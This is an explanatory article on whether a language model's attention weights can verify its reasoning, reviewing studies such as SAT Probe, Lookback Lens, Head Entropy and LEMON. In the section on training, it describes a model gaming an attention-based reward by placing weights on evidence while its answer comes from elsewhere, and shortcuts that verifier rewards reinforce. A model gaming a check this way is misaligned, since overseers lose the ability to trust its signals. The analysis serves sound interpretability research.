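# Attention weights as a check on a language model's reasoning

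## What attention weights are and what a verifiable signal would have to show

Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that a language model computes while it processes text. Each weight measures how strongly one piece of the text draws on another. Researchers can read the weights out of a running model, and many have tried to use them to check how well it reasons. Some look at the weights to see which parts of a question an answer came from. Others use them to estimate whether the answer is right, or train the model so that its weights fall where a person would want them. The results have differed between these uses, and arguments about them often go wrong because people say that attention "works" or "fails" without saying which use they mean.

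### From scores to weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Nearly all current models are based on the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. An attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector on its own. In a plain transformer, information therefore moves between tokens only through attention.

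In the attention step, the model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value vector. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes the query as a request for information. The model compares the query with the key of every available token to give each of those tokens a score. The value vector holds the information that a token passes on when another token attends to it.

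The score is the dot product of query and key (multiply them entry by entry and add up), divided by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each. Without the division, long vectors would tend to give very large scores, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training would then slow down, because the next operation barely responds to changes in that range. That operation, the softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. What comes out are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step reads:

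Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Suppose a token can attend to three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33). If the last value vector were (10, 10) instead, the weights would be the same, but the token with the smallest weight would supply more of the output than the other two together.

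In models that write text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. An answer can therefore draw on the reasoning that precedes it, but not the reverse.

Each layer runs this computation many times in parallel, in attention heads. Every head has its own matrices and so its own set of weights. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and each layer joined their outputs and multiplied the result by another matrix. Current models have many more heads. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces about half a billion weights for a text of 1,000 tokens. Some of these weights carry little meaning, because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token matches well. Much of the surplus weight goes to an "attention sink",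 usually the first token.

Half a billion numbers are too many to read, so researchers summarise them. A common summary is the attention share, the summed weight that falls on a chosen group of tokens. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) measured this share on prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with a false claim in place of X and various verbs in place of "believe". For each head, the researchers added up the weights from the last token of the prompt to the tokens of the claim. In all ten models, the average share was higher on questions the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. A longer claim can collect more weight just by having more tokens, so they repeated the comparison with the claim's length held fixed and got the same pattern.

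### Why the idea appeals, and two catches

Vaswani and colleagues remarked that attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. Brauwers and Frasincar go further and call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others. This view is appealing because the weights look like a record of what the model read, made as it was reading. They also seem to require no extra computation, since the model already computes them to produce its next token.

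Reading attention weights takes some extra engineering, though the amount needed is shrinking. Serving software such as vLLM and SGLang uses FlashAttention, which processes the text in small blocks and discards each block's scores after using them. The full table of weights therefore never reaches the processor's main memory, as Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) point out in *OrigaMI*. One remedy is to use slower "eager" attention, as the false-belief experiment did for all ten models. Another is to keep the fast computation and recompute a single map alongside it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes this for a robot-control model, where one head's map takes one small matrix multiplication and a softmax. Blum and colleagues instead modified FlashAttention to export every weight above a chosen threshold, and they report negligible overhead for their system.

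Changes in model design pose a harder problem. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) catalogued 59 model releases and classed 17 of the 27 from 2026 as hybrids, which combine different attention mechanisms in one model. None of the releases they recorded from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid. Some hybrids only limit certain layers to nearby tokens, and those layers still have ordinary attention weights. Others use linear-attention or state-space layers, which compress all earlier text into a fixed-size running summary and keep no separate entry for each past token. In Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3, only a minority of layers use full attention, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

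The weights in a hybrid model's remaining softmax layers may not fully show how it looks up information. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that, in the hybrids it examines, the linear-attention layers build the query that softmax attention then uses to find the relevant token. The softmax weights therefore show which token the search found, but not how the model formed the query.

### Three uses of the same numbers

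Attention weights can serve as an explanation, a predictor or a training target, but we can infer little about the other uses from evidence for one.

To serve as an explanation, attention weights should identify the inputs that the model relied on. A model relies on part of its input to the extent that removing or altering that part would change the output. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses attention as an explanation by scoring input tokens on how consistently the strongest attention falls on them across layers. Researchers usually check such a score with an intervention test, in which they delete, replace or block something and measure the effect on the output.

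In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. They recommend that tests of faithfulness leave out human judgement and labels, since people know what a model should have used but can't see whether it did. By that standard, a high share of attention on evidence tokens (the parts of the input that annotators marked as necessary) is a finding about plausibility. They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies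 and a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

A correctness predictor uses some statistic of the model's internals to estimate whether an answer is right. The statistic doesn't have to explain anything. The standard measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that higher scores tend to go with incorrect answers. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) applies the measure layer by layer to find where in a model attention best separates correct from incorrect solutions.

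Attention supervision is training that pushes the attention weights toward a chosen pattern, such as more weight on evidence tokens. It succeeds if the trained model performs better.

Attention weights can explain a model's answers faithfully without predicting whether those answers are correct. Suppose a question gives a train's departure time of 9:40, a journey time of 50 minutes and the price of a ticket, and asks when the train arrives. A model attends to the two times and relies only on them, but sometimes adds them incorrectly. Its weights faithfully show which information it used, but they look the same whether it gives the correct answer, 10:30, or a wrong one, such as 10:20.

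Conversely, a signal can predict whether the model is right without explaining its reasoning. In an example adapted from Jacovi and Goldberg, who used it to make a related point, the highlighted tokens are random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlighting predicts correctness perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but is worthless as an explanation because the words are random. It would also make a poor training target, since moving weight from punctuation to content words does not teach a model to add 50 minutes to 9:40.

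Finally, suppose that developers train a model to put its weights on the two times, and its accuracy goes up. But the weights now fall on the two times for every question, so they can no longer help predict whether an answer is right. They may not explain the answers either, if the model has also learned from its training data that trains in such puzzles tend to arrive on the half-hour.

Real results show similar splits. In the visual puzzles of *Mind's Eye* (2026), models that attended more to the correct option were right more often. But even in the quarter of cases with the most such attention, accuracy stayed well below the human level of over 80%. *COMPASS* (2026) starts from the observation that researchers can decode properties akin to correctness from the outputs of several heads, while only a small subset of those heads change the model's answer when someone intervenes on them. (Those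 are head outputs, which include the value vectors, so the result bears on the weights only indirectly.)

Researchers hold three main views of attention weights, roughly one for each use. The first is that attention carries information about whether an answer is correct. The second, which goes back to a dispute in 2019, is that attention weights do not explain why a model produced its output. The third is that attention is worth training whatever it explains, because models with better-placed attention perform better. These views are compatible, which is part of why the debate is hard to follow.

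### What "verifiable" would require

Calling attention a verifiable signal of reasoning quality is a stronger claim than any of these views alone. It implies that attention meets at least four conditions, and a signal could meet some of them without meeting the rest.

**Others must be able to recompute it.** This requires the model's parameters, which only the developer has if the model is closed. Even with the parameters, exact repetition is rare, because computers round numbers in ways that depend on the hardware and on how many requests the machine handles at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, set to always choose the most likely token, produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites measurements by Yuan and colleagues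 in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across twelve hardware and software set-ups.

A checker can test reported internals without getting the model to write the same text again. The checker feeds the finished text back in, recomputes the internals in a single pass and sees whether they match the reported ones within normal rounding noise. Karvonen and colleagues did this with compressed records of a model's activations, and two tokens of output were enough to tell almost always whether a provider had secretly run a coarser version of the model. Attention weights should allow the same kind of check, although these experiments did not use them. A match would prove that the model computes these numbers on this text, but not that the model wrote it. As the same researchers stress, a dishonest provider could take text from anywhere, run it through the model and hand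 over internals that pass the check.

**A verifiable signal must track the reasoning and not only the final answer.** Many models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. In training, developers often use a verifier reward, in which a program checks and scores only the final answer. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual form, a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The program can also check the answer against rules, as in *RLVE* (2025), where a Sudoku verifier accepts any grid that satisfies the constraints. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3.

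Such a reward cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky one. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the fraction 16/64, where cancelling the two sixes is an invalid method but gives the correct answer, 1/4. They gave leading 2025 models 32 problems that a small model had solved only by unsound reasoning. The rate of correct answers with unsound reasoning ranged from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. The problems were chosen to invite this error, so the everyday rate is presumably lower.

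Outside mathematics, models also reach right answers despite flawed reasoning. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, had people label each step in 437 chains of thought about given documents. Of the chains with at least one step that the documents did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The selection matters here too, because the researchers picked chains on which automatic judges disagreed. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50–69% of correct answers from three models with seven to eight billion parameters had flawed reasoning.

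If a substantial share of correct answers rest on bad reasoning, a high AUROC against final answers cannot by itself show that attention tracks reasoning quality. A more telling test would check whether, among correct answers, the signal separates those reached by sound reasoning from those reached by bad reasoning. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) takes another approach, labelling individual stretches of reasoning as good or bad and measuring how much the answer attends to each. Other language models assigned the labels, so the measure is only as reliable as their judgement.

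**It must add to signals that are easier to obtain.** A model already supplies a probability for each token it writes, and it can be prompted to state its confidence. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, compared these signals with a score based on how widely each head spreads its weights. Averaged over five models and five datasets, the attention score reached an AUROC of 0.736. The model's stated certainty reached 0.655, and token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, reached 0.646. The attention score was clearly ahead on average, though token entropy did better on one of the five models, Llama-3.1-8B. A higher AUROC alone doesn't show how much the attention score would improve a predictor that already uses token probabilities. The improvement may be small if the two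 signals make their mistakes on the same questions.

**The signal must hold up on new tasks and under training.** Ostmeier and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the attention spread of individual heads. These scored 0.867 on the kind of question they were trained on, but their scores dropped by 0.131 on other datasets, leaving them no better than the plain average, which needs no training. Classifiers that used the model's hidden states, its internal vectors, started at nearly the same score and fell by 0.299. Some signals reverse from one task to another. The average Lookback Lens score, which compares attention to the given context with attention to the model's own newly written text, reached 0.719 on trivia questions but 0.376 on mathematics problems, so a user who had calibrated it on trivia would have trusted the wrong mathematics answers.

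Training on the signal is the harder test, because training changes the model being measured. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a sensible standard: a reward may be imperfect, but it must be "reliable enough that optimizing it improves the real task." Verifier rewards do not always meet this standard. Mang and colleagues argue that when a model can reach an answer by a shortcut, such as recalling it from memory, a reward for the answer alone reinforces the shortcut. A reward based on attention weights could also be satisfied by a shortcut. A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights, so a model rewarded for attending to the evidence could learn to place its weights there while the value vectors at those tokens contribute almost nothing. The attention map would then show strong attention to the evidence even though the answer came from somewhere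 else.

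## The case that attention to the question and its context predicts correct answers

This view is less demanding than the other two because it requires only that right answers score higher than wrong ones. In the strongest version of the case, a small classifier can read the attention weights in the same pass that produces the answer, and it flags wrong answers better than the model's own stated certainty does. Its performance also drops less on unfamiliar subjects than that of classifiers that read the hidden states, and it can give a warning before the model starts writing. Each of these claims has some experimental support, though some rest on work by a single research group and on fairly small models.

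### Attention to the name in the question

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) treats a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. A question about the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born has one constraint, the player's name. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two, the author and the dates. Earlier research had suggested that attention carries facts from the tokens of a name to the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. Weak attention to the name might then mean that the fact doesn't reach that last token.

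Their method, SAT Probe, takes the attention weight from the last token of the prompt to the constraint, in every head of every layer. If the constraint spans several tokens, it takes the largest weight among them. A logistic regression then multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer satisfies the constraint. With two constraints, the method estimates a probability for each and multiplies them. The researchers tested it on more than 40,000 prompts in ten datasets, using Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

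SAT Probe did about as well as the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer), and often slightly worse. These averages combine subjects with very different results. For Llama-2-7B, the two methods did about equally well on the birth years of basketball players, with an AUROC of 0.81 for attention and 0.82 for confidence. On people's citizenship, attention reached 0.71, while confidence was barely better than guessing at 0.51. A classifier that used both usually did best, because the two methods made different mistakes. In some cases the model was confident in a wrong answer but hardly attended to the name.

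Unlike confidence, attention could also indicate which of two constraints an answer had broken. In the two smaller models, weights from the first half of the layers were usually enough to predict whether an answer would be correct, so a system could abandon one that was likely to be wrong and save half the computing time.

The probe may largely be detecting whether the model recognises a player's name. Attention to the name tracked how famous the player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models, and the models answered more accurately about famous players. Fame doesn't fully explain the probe's results, since on Llama-2-7B's basketball questions fame alone predicted correctness less well (0.74) than attention did. Someone also has to mark the constraint tokens, which is easy for questions built from a template and harder for ordinary ones.

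### Attention to a source text

Models also make mistakes when the correct facts are right in front of them, for instance by adding to a summary a sum of money that the article never mentions. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, call these errors contextual hallucinations and suspected that they occur when a model attends too much to its own writing and too little to the source. For each head and each new token, they calculated a lookback ratio:

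lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

Here A(context) is the average weight per token on the given text, and A(new) is the average weight per token on what the model has written so far. Because the ratio uses averages, it can be low even when most of the weight is on the context. For example, if a head puts 0.6 of its weight on a context of 100 tokens and 0.4 on 20 new tokens, the averages are 0.006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.006 / 0.026, or about 0.23.

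Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. The researchers averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on these averages to tell faithful stretches from hallucinated ones. The training data was 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about a passage, in which GPT-4o had marked the hallucinated parts. People also checked 70 examples, and GPT-4o's judgements agreed with theirs 97% of the time.

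They compared the result with classifiers trained on the model's hidden states. When each stretch of text was either faithful or hallucinated, the two approaches had similar scores. A detector trained on questions and tested on summaries reached 0.853 with lookback ratios and 0.836 with the best hidden layer. When the tasks were swapped, hidden states scored higher, 0.847 to 0.820. The more realistic test cut the text into blocks of eight tokens, which could mix faithful and hallucinated content. Hidden states then did much better on the task they had been trained on, with up to 0.974 against 0.871, but fell below 0.60 on the other task. Lookback ratios fell to 0.66 on the other task, which is better but still too low to rely on.

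The learned coefficients show that more attention to the context went with faithful text in many heads and with unfaithful text in many others. Even for this method, then, more attention to the source is not better as a general rule. When the detector moved from questions to summaries, it scored 0.754 with only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients, 0.744 with only the 100 most negative, and 0.853 with all heads. Chuang and colleagues guess that the heads with negative coefficients keep the model's writing consistent with itself.

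The researchers used the detector to improve the model's summaries. At each step, they had Llama-2-7B draft eight possible continuations and kept the one the detector rated most faithful. The share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6% on a dataset the detector had not been trained on.

LLM-Check, a 2024 method by Sriramanan and colleagues, is meant to work without a trained classifier. Its attention score averages the logarithms of the weights that each token puts on itself, and low values are supposed to indicate hallucination. Computing the score requires no labels, but using it to make decisions does. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes choosing the best layer and a threshold on a validation set. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language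 Models*, tested the score with four models and seven datasets and found AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.77. A classifier trained on the same quantities reached 0.72 to 0.86, because averaging over all heads had discarded much of the useful information.

### Head Entropy

The methods above depend on where attention goes. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, ignored that and measured only how widely each head spreads its weights. Their measure is the 2-Rényi entropy:

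H = −log(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

where a₁ to aₙ are the weights that one token puts on the n tokens available to it. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that two tokens drawn at random, according to the weights, turn out to be the same token. Concentrated weights make that likely and the entropy low.

If a head puts weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on four tokens, the squared weights are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. They add up to 0.52, so the entropy is −log(0.52), or about 0.65. With uniform weights of 0.25, the squares add up to 0.25 and the entropy is about 1.39, the highest possible for four tokens. Raising e to the entropy gives the effective number of tokens the head attends to, which is 4 for the uniform head and about 1.9 for the concentrated one.

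The method divides the text into sections, namely the question with its context, any reasoning text, and the answer. For each head it averages the entropy over all the tokens in a section, so that a section of any length yields one number per head. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the answer is correct:

P(correct) = σ(β₁H₁ + β₂H₂ + … + βₘHₘ + b)

Here m is the number of heads, the β's and b are learned, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training includes an ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each coefficient and pushes many of them to exactly zero. The predictor is therefore sparse, meaning it uses only some of the heads. The researchers estimate that computing the entropies and running the regression adds less than 1% to the computation needed to produce an answer.

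They chose this entropy because of an argument about training. They reason that if a training step could easily shift a head's attention weights, the model has not learned that pattern firmly, and an answer that depends on it is less likely to be grounded in the training data. They measure how easily the weights shift by the norm of the softmax's Jacobian, the table of how much each weight changes when each score changes, and they state that this norm rises with the entropy. That isn't true in general. Equal weights on two tokens give a norm of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69, while equal weights on 100 tokens give a norm of only about 0.1 and an entropy of 4.61. The researchers did find that average entropy fell during the training of OLMo2-1B, a small open model. They present the argument as motivation, not as a guarantee, and the measured performance doesn't depend on it.

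The experiments covered five models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Of the three datasets, TriviaQA asks short general-knowledge questions without supporting text. HotpotQA supplies passages averaging more than 1,200 tokens and asks questions that require combining facts from them. MedMCQA contains multiple-choice medical questions. The researchers did not run the largest model on HotpotQA. For each dataset, they trained on 50,000 questions and labelled an answer correct if it matched the reference.

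They compared Head Entropy with six other signals. Four are scores that need no trained classifier: token probabilities, token entropy, the model's stated certainty and LLM-Check's attention score. The other two are logistic regressions, one on the final layer's hidden states and one on lookback ratios. On the dataset it was trained on, Head Entropy averaged 0.88, just ahead of the lookback ratios at 0.86. The larger difference appeared when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other two:

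| Model | Head Entropy, new datasets | Lookback ratios, new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The paper summarises this as an average relative gain of 8.5% in AUROC, or about 0.06 in absolute terms. Two small Qwen models account for most of the gain, and the largest model showed almost none. Both methods performed much worse outside the dataset they were trained on, and for the two Llama models a score of 0.68 means that nearly one in three pairs of right and wrong answers were ranked in the wrong order.

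### A warning before the answer

Head Entropy can also run on the question and its context alone. The regression then predicts whether the model will answer correctly before the model has produced any text. It averaged 0.74, compared with 0.63 for a regression on final-layer hidden states, and it improved with model size, from 0.72 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.81 for the largest. A system could use a prediction of failure to send the question to a stronger model without first generating a bad answer.

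The comparison probably understates how well hidden states predict errors. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) also predicts errors from the prompt, but trains a small, separate attention layer to choose which positions' hidden states to read. It reports an AUROC of 0.88 in one setting. This suggests that a good part of the 0.11 gap comes from how simply the baseline read the hidden states, although the models and datasets differ, so the result doesn't show that hidden states are the better predictor.

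Before the answer, there is no reasoning to evaluate, so a predictor that works at that point must be estimating how hard or unfamiliar the question is for the model. At that point, Head Entropy predicts correctness well on TriviaQA and MedMCQA (0.79 on each), where success depends largely on what the model already knows, and poorly on HotpotQA (0.60), where the model has to find and combine facts in the passages.

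A classifier that saw only the words of the question might learn some of the same things, such as which medical specialties give a model trouble. Ostmeier and colleagues did not test one. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) shows why such a control is useful. On one popular hallucination benchmark, a simple comparison of answer texts, with no access to any model's internals, scored 0.98. That benchmark's prompts contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer, a flaw that Ostmeier and colleagues' tests do not share. Still, without a text-only control, nobody can tell how much of the early signal requires looking inside the model.

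### Why entropy is silent about the right inputs

The entropy of a head's weights stays the same if the weights are shuffled among the tokens. In the worked example, the entropy is 0.65 whether the weight of 0.7 falls on a train's departure time, the ticket price or a comma. The predictor therefore cannot distinguish a model that attends to the relevant numbers from one that attends just as narrowly to irrelevant ones, so a high AUROC is not evidence that the model relied on the right inputs.

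Because of attention sinks, low entropy can in practice mean either a precise lookup or no lookup at all. If a head that finds no relevant token puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token, its entropy is about 0.1, lower than that of most heads that are retrieving information. The regression works around this by giving some heads positive coefficients and others negative ones, although the researchers say their theory doesn't explain which heads get which sign.

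Binkowski and colleagues argue that several attention-based detectors have been measuring sinks. When later tokens put more weight on a sink, they have less left for themselves, which lowers LLM-Check's score. Their own detector uses only the average weight that the most-attended tokens receive in each head. It beat six other attention-based methods in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by about 1%. They note that this is a correlation and that nobody has yet shown that changing the sinks would change the error rate. Still, if much of the signal comes from tokens with almost no meaning, a detector that works may depend very little on the content of the input.

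Ostmeier and colleagues offer limited evidence for their suggestion that the location of attention "may be redundant given spread". The only location-based method they tested was the lookback ratio, which divides the text into two regions. They did not include SAT Probe, which measures attention to the exact words that constrain an answer, among their baselines.

### Attention maps as pictures

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) kept the whole layout of each attention map instead of reducing it to one number. They fixed the input at 256 tokens, so that every head's weights formed a 256 × 256 grid, and treated each grid as an image. They trained a network, AP-MAE, to fill in hidden patches of these images, then used its internal summaries of the maps to sort each head's maps into clusters of similar shapes, such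 as diagonals, vertical stripes or squares. A set of decision trees then used the clusters to predict whether the model's next token was correct.

The models were StarCoder2 with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, and the tasks involved completing Java code. Half of the samples for each task were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. AP-MAE's predictions were right 55% to 70% of the time. Accuracy was highest on the task of predicting where a line ends, and stayed between 55% and 60% on variable names and text strings. This accuracy is modest for a method that needs its own vision network. The paper presents the predictions mainly as a way to find attention heads worth studying more closely, and its main experiments include no baseline from token probabilities or hidden states.

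In a follow-up experiment, the researchers switched off small groups of the heads that were most informative for predicting correctness and measured the effect on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong predictions. The largest net gain was 271 correct predictions, on the line-ending task. But gains appeared whether the removed heads had pointed toward a correct answer or a wrong one, and removing several hundred of either kind left no correct predictions. A head's value as a predictor therefore doesn't show whether the head helps the model.

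### Against simpler signals, and on new ground

The studies did not all run the same comparisons:

| Method | Labelled data | Compared with token probabilities | Compared with hidden states | Outside its training domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Probe (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | Part of each dataset of 756 to 13,631 questions, with constraint tokens marked | About equal; best when combined | Not tested | No test on an unseen dataset |
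| Lookback Lens (Chuang and colleagues) | About 1,000 to 2,700 outputs with hallucinations marked | Not tested in the original study | Similar on clean stretches; worse in domain but better outside it on mixed blocks | 0.82–0.85 on clean stretches, 0.66 on mixed blocks |
| LLM-Check's attention score | None for the score; a validation set for the threshold | Behind on medical questions with Llama-3.2-3B (0.52 to 0.68) | Behind in the same test (0.52 to 0.56) | No classifier to transfer |
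| Head Entropy (Ostmeier and colleagues) | About 10,000 answers | Ahead | Ahead | 0.76, down from 0.88 |
| AP-MAE (Katzy and colleagues) | 10,000 samples per task | Not tested | Not tested | One classifier per task |

Head Entropy has the strongest record here, but its lead over token probabilities varies. Its reported margin over the best untrained score is 0.07 to 0.21, yet in a more detailed table for medical questions with Llama-3.2-3B, it scores 0.72 and token probabilities score 0.68. A user would need access to the model's weights and about 10,000 labelled answers to gain that 0.04.

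*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found that detectors trained in English or Arabic performed worse in the other language for all six models. The detectors used a mixture of hidden-state, attention and probability features, so the result doesn't show whether the attention features transferred better than the others.

Moving to a new model is harder still, because a head's position in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, leaves the model's computation unchanged, so there is no reason to expect head 13 of layer 30 to do the same job in two models. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared lookback ratios on one hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and found almost no correlation between matching positions (0.04). They then trained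 detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth, repeating this for each of the six. Lookback ratios scored 0.515 and hidden states 0.514, both close to guessing, while token probabilities, which mean the same thing in every model, reached 0.598.

LEMON, their own detector, uses both attention weights and token probabilities, and the order of the heads within a layer doesn't affect its result. It scored 0.694 on the unseen models, 0.656 without token probabilities, and 0.645 without attention. This is better evidence than any of the direct comparisons above that attention adds something to token probabilities, the easiest signal to get, and it agrees with what Yuksekgonul and colleagues found when they combined the two. In a further test, on new question-answering datasets as well as new models, LEMON averaged 0.677 against 0.538 for token probabilities. The attention signal is therefore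 real and partly shared between models, but at this level roughly a third of the comparisons between correct and hallucinated text are still wrong. The largest model in the tests of attention-based predictors described above was Llama-2-70B, which dates from 2023.

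## The case that attention over the written reasoning separates sound from unsound reasoning

A predictor can flag wrong answers just by detecting which questions are hard for the model. The stronger claim is that attention over the written reasoning shows whether that reasoning is sound. Researchers can test this claim because many models write out a chain of thought, also called a trace. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 report such a signal, but only the one on formal proofs checks the reasoning itself. The others mainly check whether the answer was right, which is a weaker test because models often reach right answers through bad reasoning.

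### Answers that follow the reasoning in order

Attention can reveal something about the reasoning only if the answer draws on that reasoning. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied whether it does in three small models that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its larger model R1. Suppressing the reasoning lowered the models' accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems by about ten points. The researchers then divided each text into question, reasoning and answer, and measured how much of the answer's attention went to each part. The largest share went to the answer itself, the next largest to the reasoning, and the smallest to the question.

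This is partly because the reasoning is usually much longer than the question. Some heads in the early layers put much of their weight on the reasoning only because they spread it almost evenly over everything. Certain heads in the middle layers were more selective. As the model wrote its answer, their attention moved through the reasoning from beginning to end, which appears as a diagonal line on an attention map. The line often stopped near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished one solution and begun to check it.

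*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* argues that this orderly movement, which it calls benign self-reading, goes with correct answers. To measure the movement, the researchers compute an attention centroid for each token of the answer. This is the average position in the reasoning to which the token attends:

centroid = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ

Here t₁ to tₙ are the positions of the n reasoning tokens, on a scale that ends at 1, and w₁ to wₙ are the answer token's weights on them, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose an answer token puts 0.1 of its weight on a reasoning token at position 0.2, 0.2 on one at position 0.8, and the rest outside the reasoning. Rescaling turns the two weights into 1/3 and 2/3, so the centroid is 0.2/3 + 1.6/3 = 0.6. In benign self-reading, the centroid drifts from near 0 to near 1 over the course of the answer. If the model spreads its weight evenly over the reasoning,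 every answer token has a centroid of about 0.5, so the centroid does not drift. In benign self-reading, attention also keeps returning to a few key passages, such as the plan or the conclusion.

Three annotators looked for the pattern in 200 randomly chosen solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and then in a balanced set of 100. All the solutions came from the eight-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The annotators disagreed on three solutions in the random set, which the table leaves out:

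| Solutions | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Random set, correct | 159 | 12 |
| Random set, incorrect | 3 | 23 |
| Balanced set, correct | 48 | 2 |
| Balanced set, incorrect | 4 | 46 |

In the random set, the pattern is missing from 23 of the 26 wrong solutions but also from 12 correct ones, so about a third of the solutions without it are correct. As a yes-or-no predictor, the pattern has an AUROC of about 0.91 on the random set and 0.94 on the balanced one. These figures are high for a judgement made by eye, and may be inflated. The researchers do not say that they hid the correctness of the answers from the annotators, and an annotator who knows that an answer is wrong can easily see disorder in an ambiguous map. The researchers also have several formulas that would avoid this problem, including the correlation between a token's place in the answer and its centroid,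 but they report no AUROC for them.

The diagonal may show only that the answer retells the reasoning in order, and a model can retell bad reasoning as neatly as good reasoning. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r), which comes to 6r² − 4r − 24. It lost the −24 partway through its reasoning, wrote that "C is 0" for the constant term, and answered 6r² − 4r. The diagonal still appeared. One head did help to locate the mistake. Just before "C is 0", it attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is zero and can be ignored. But the same head also attended to the correct −24, so the model got the answer wrong despite attending to the information it needed.

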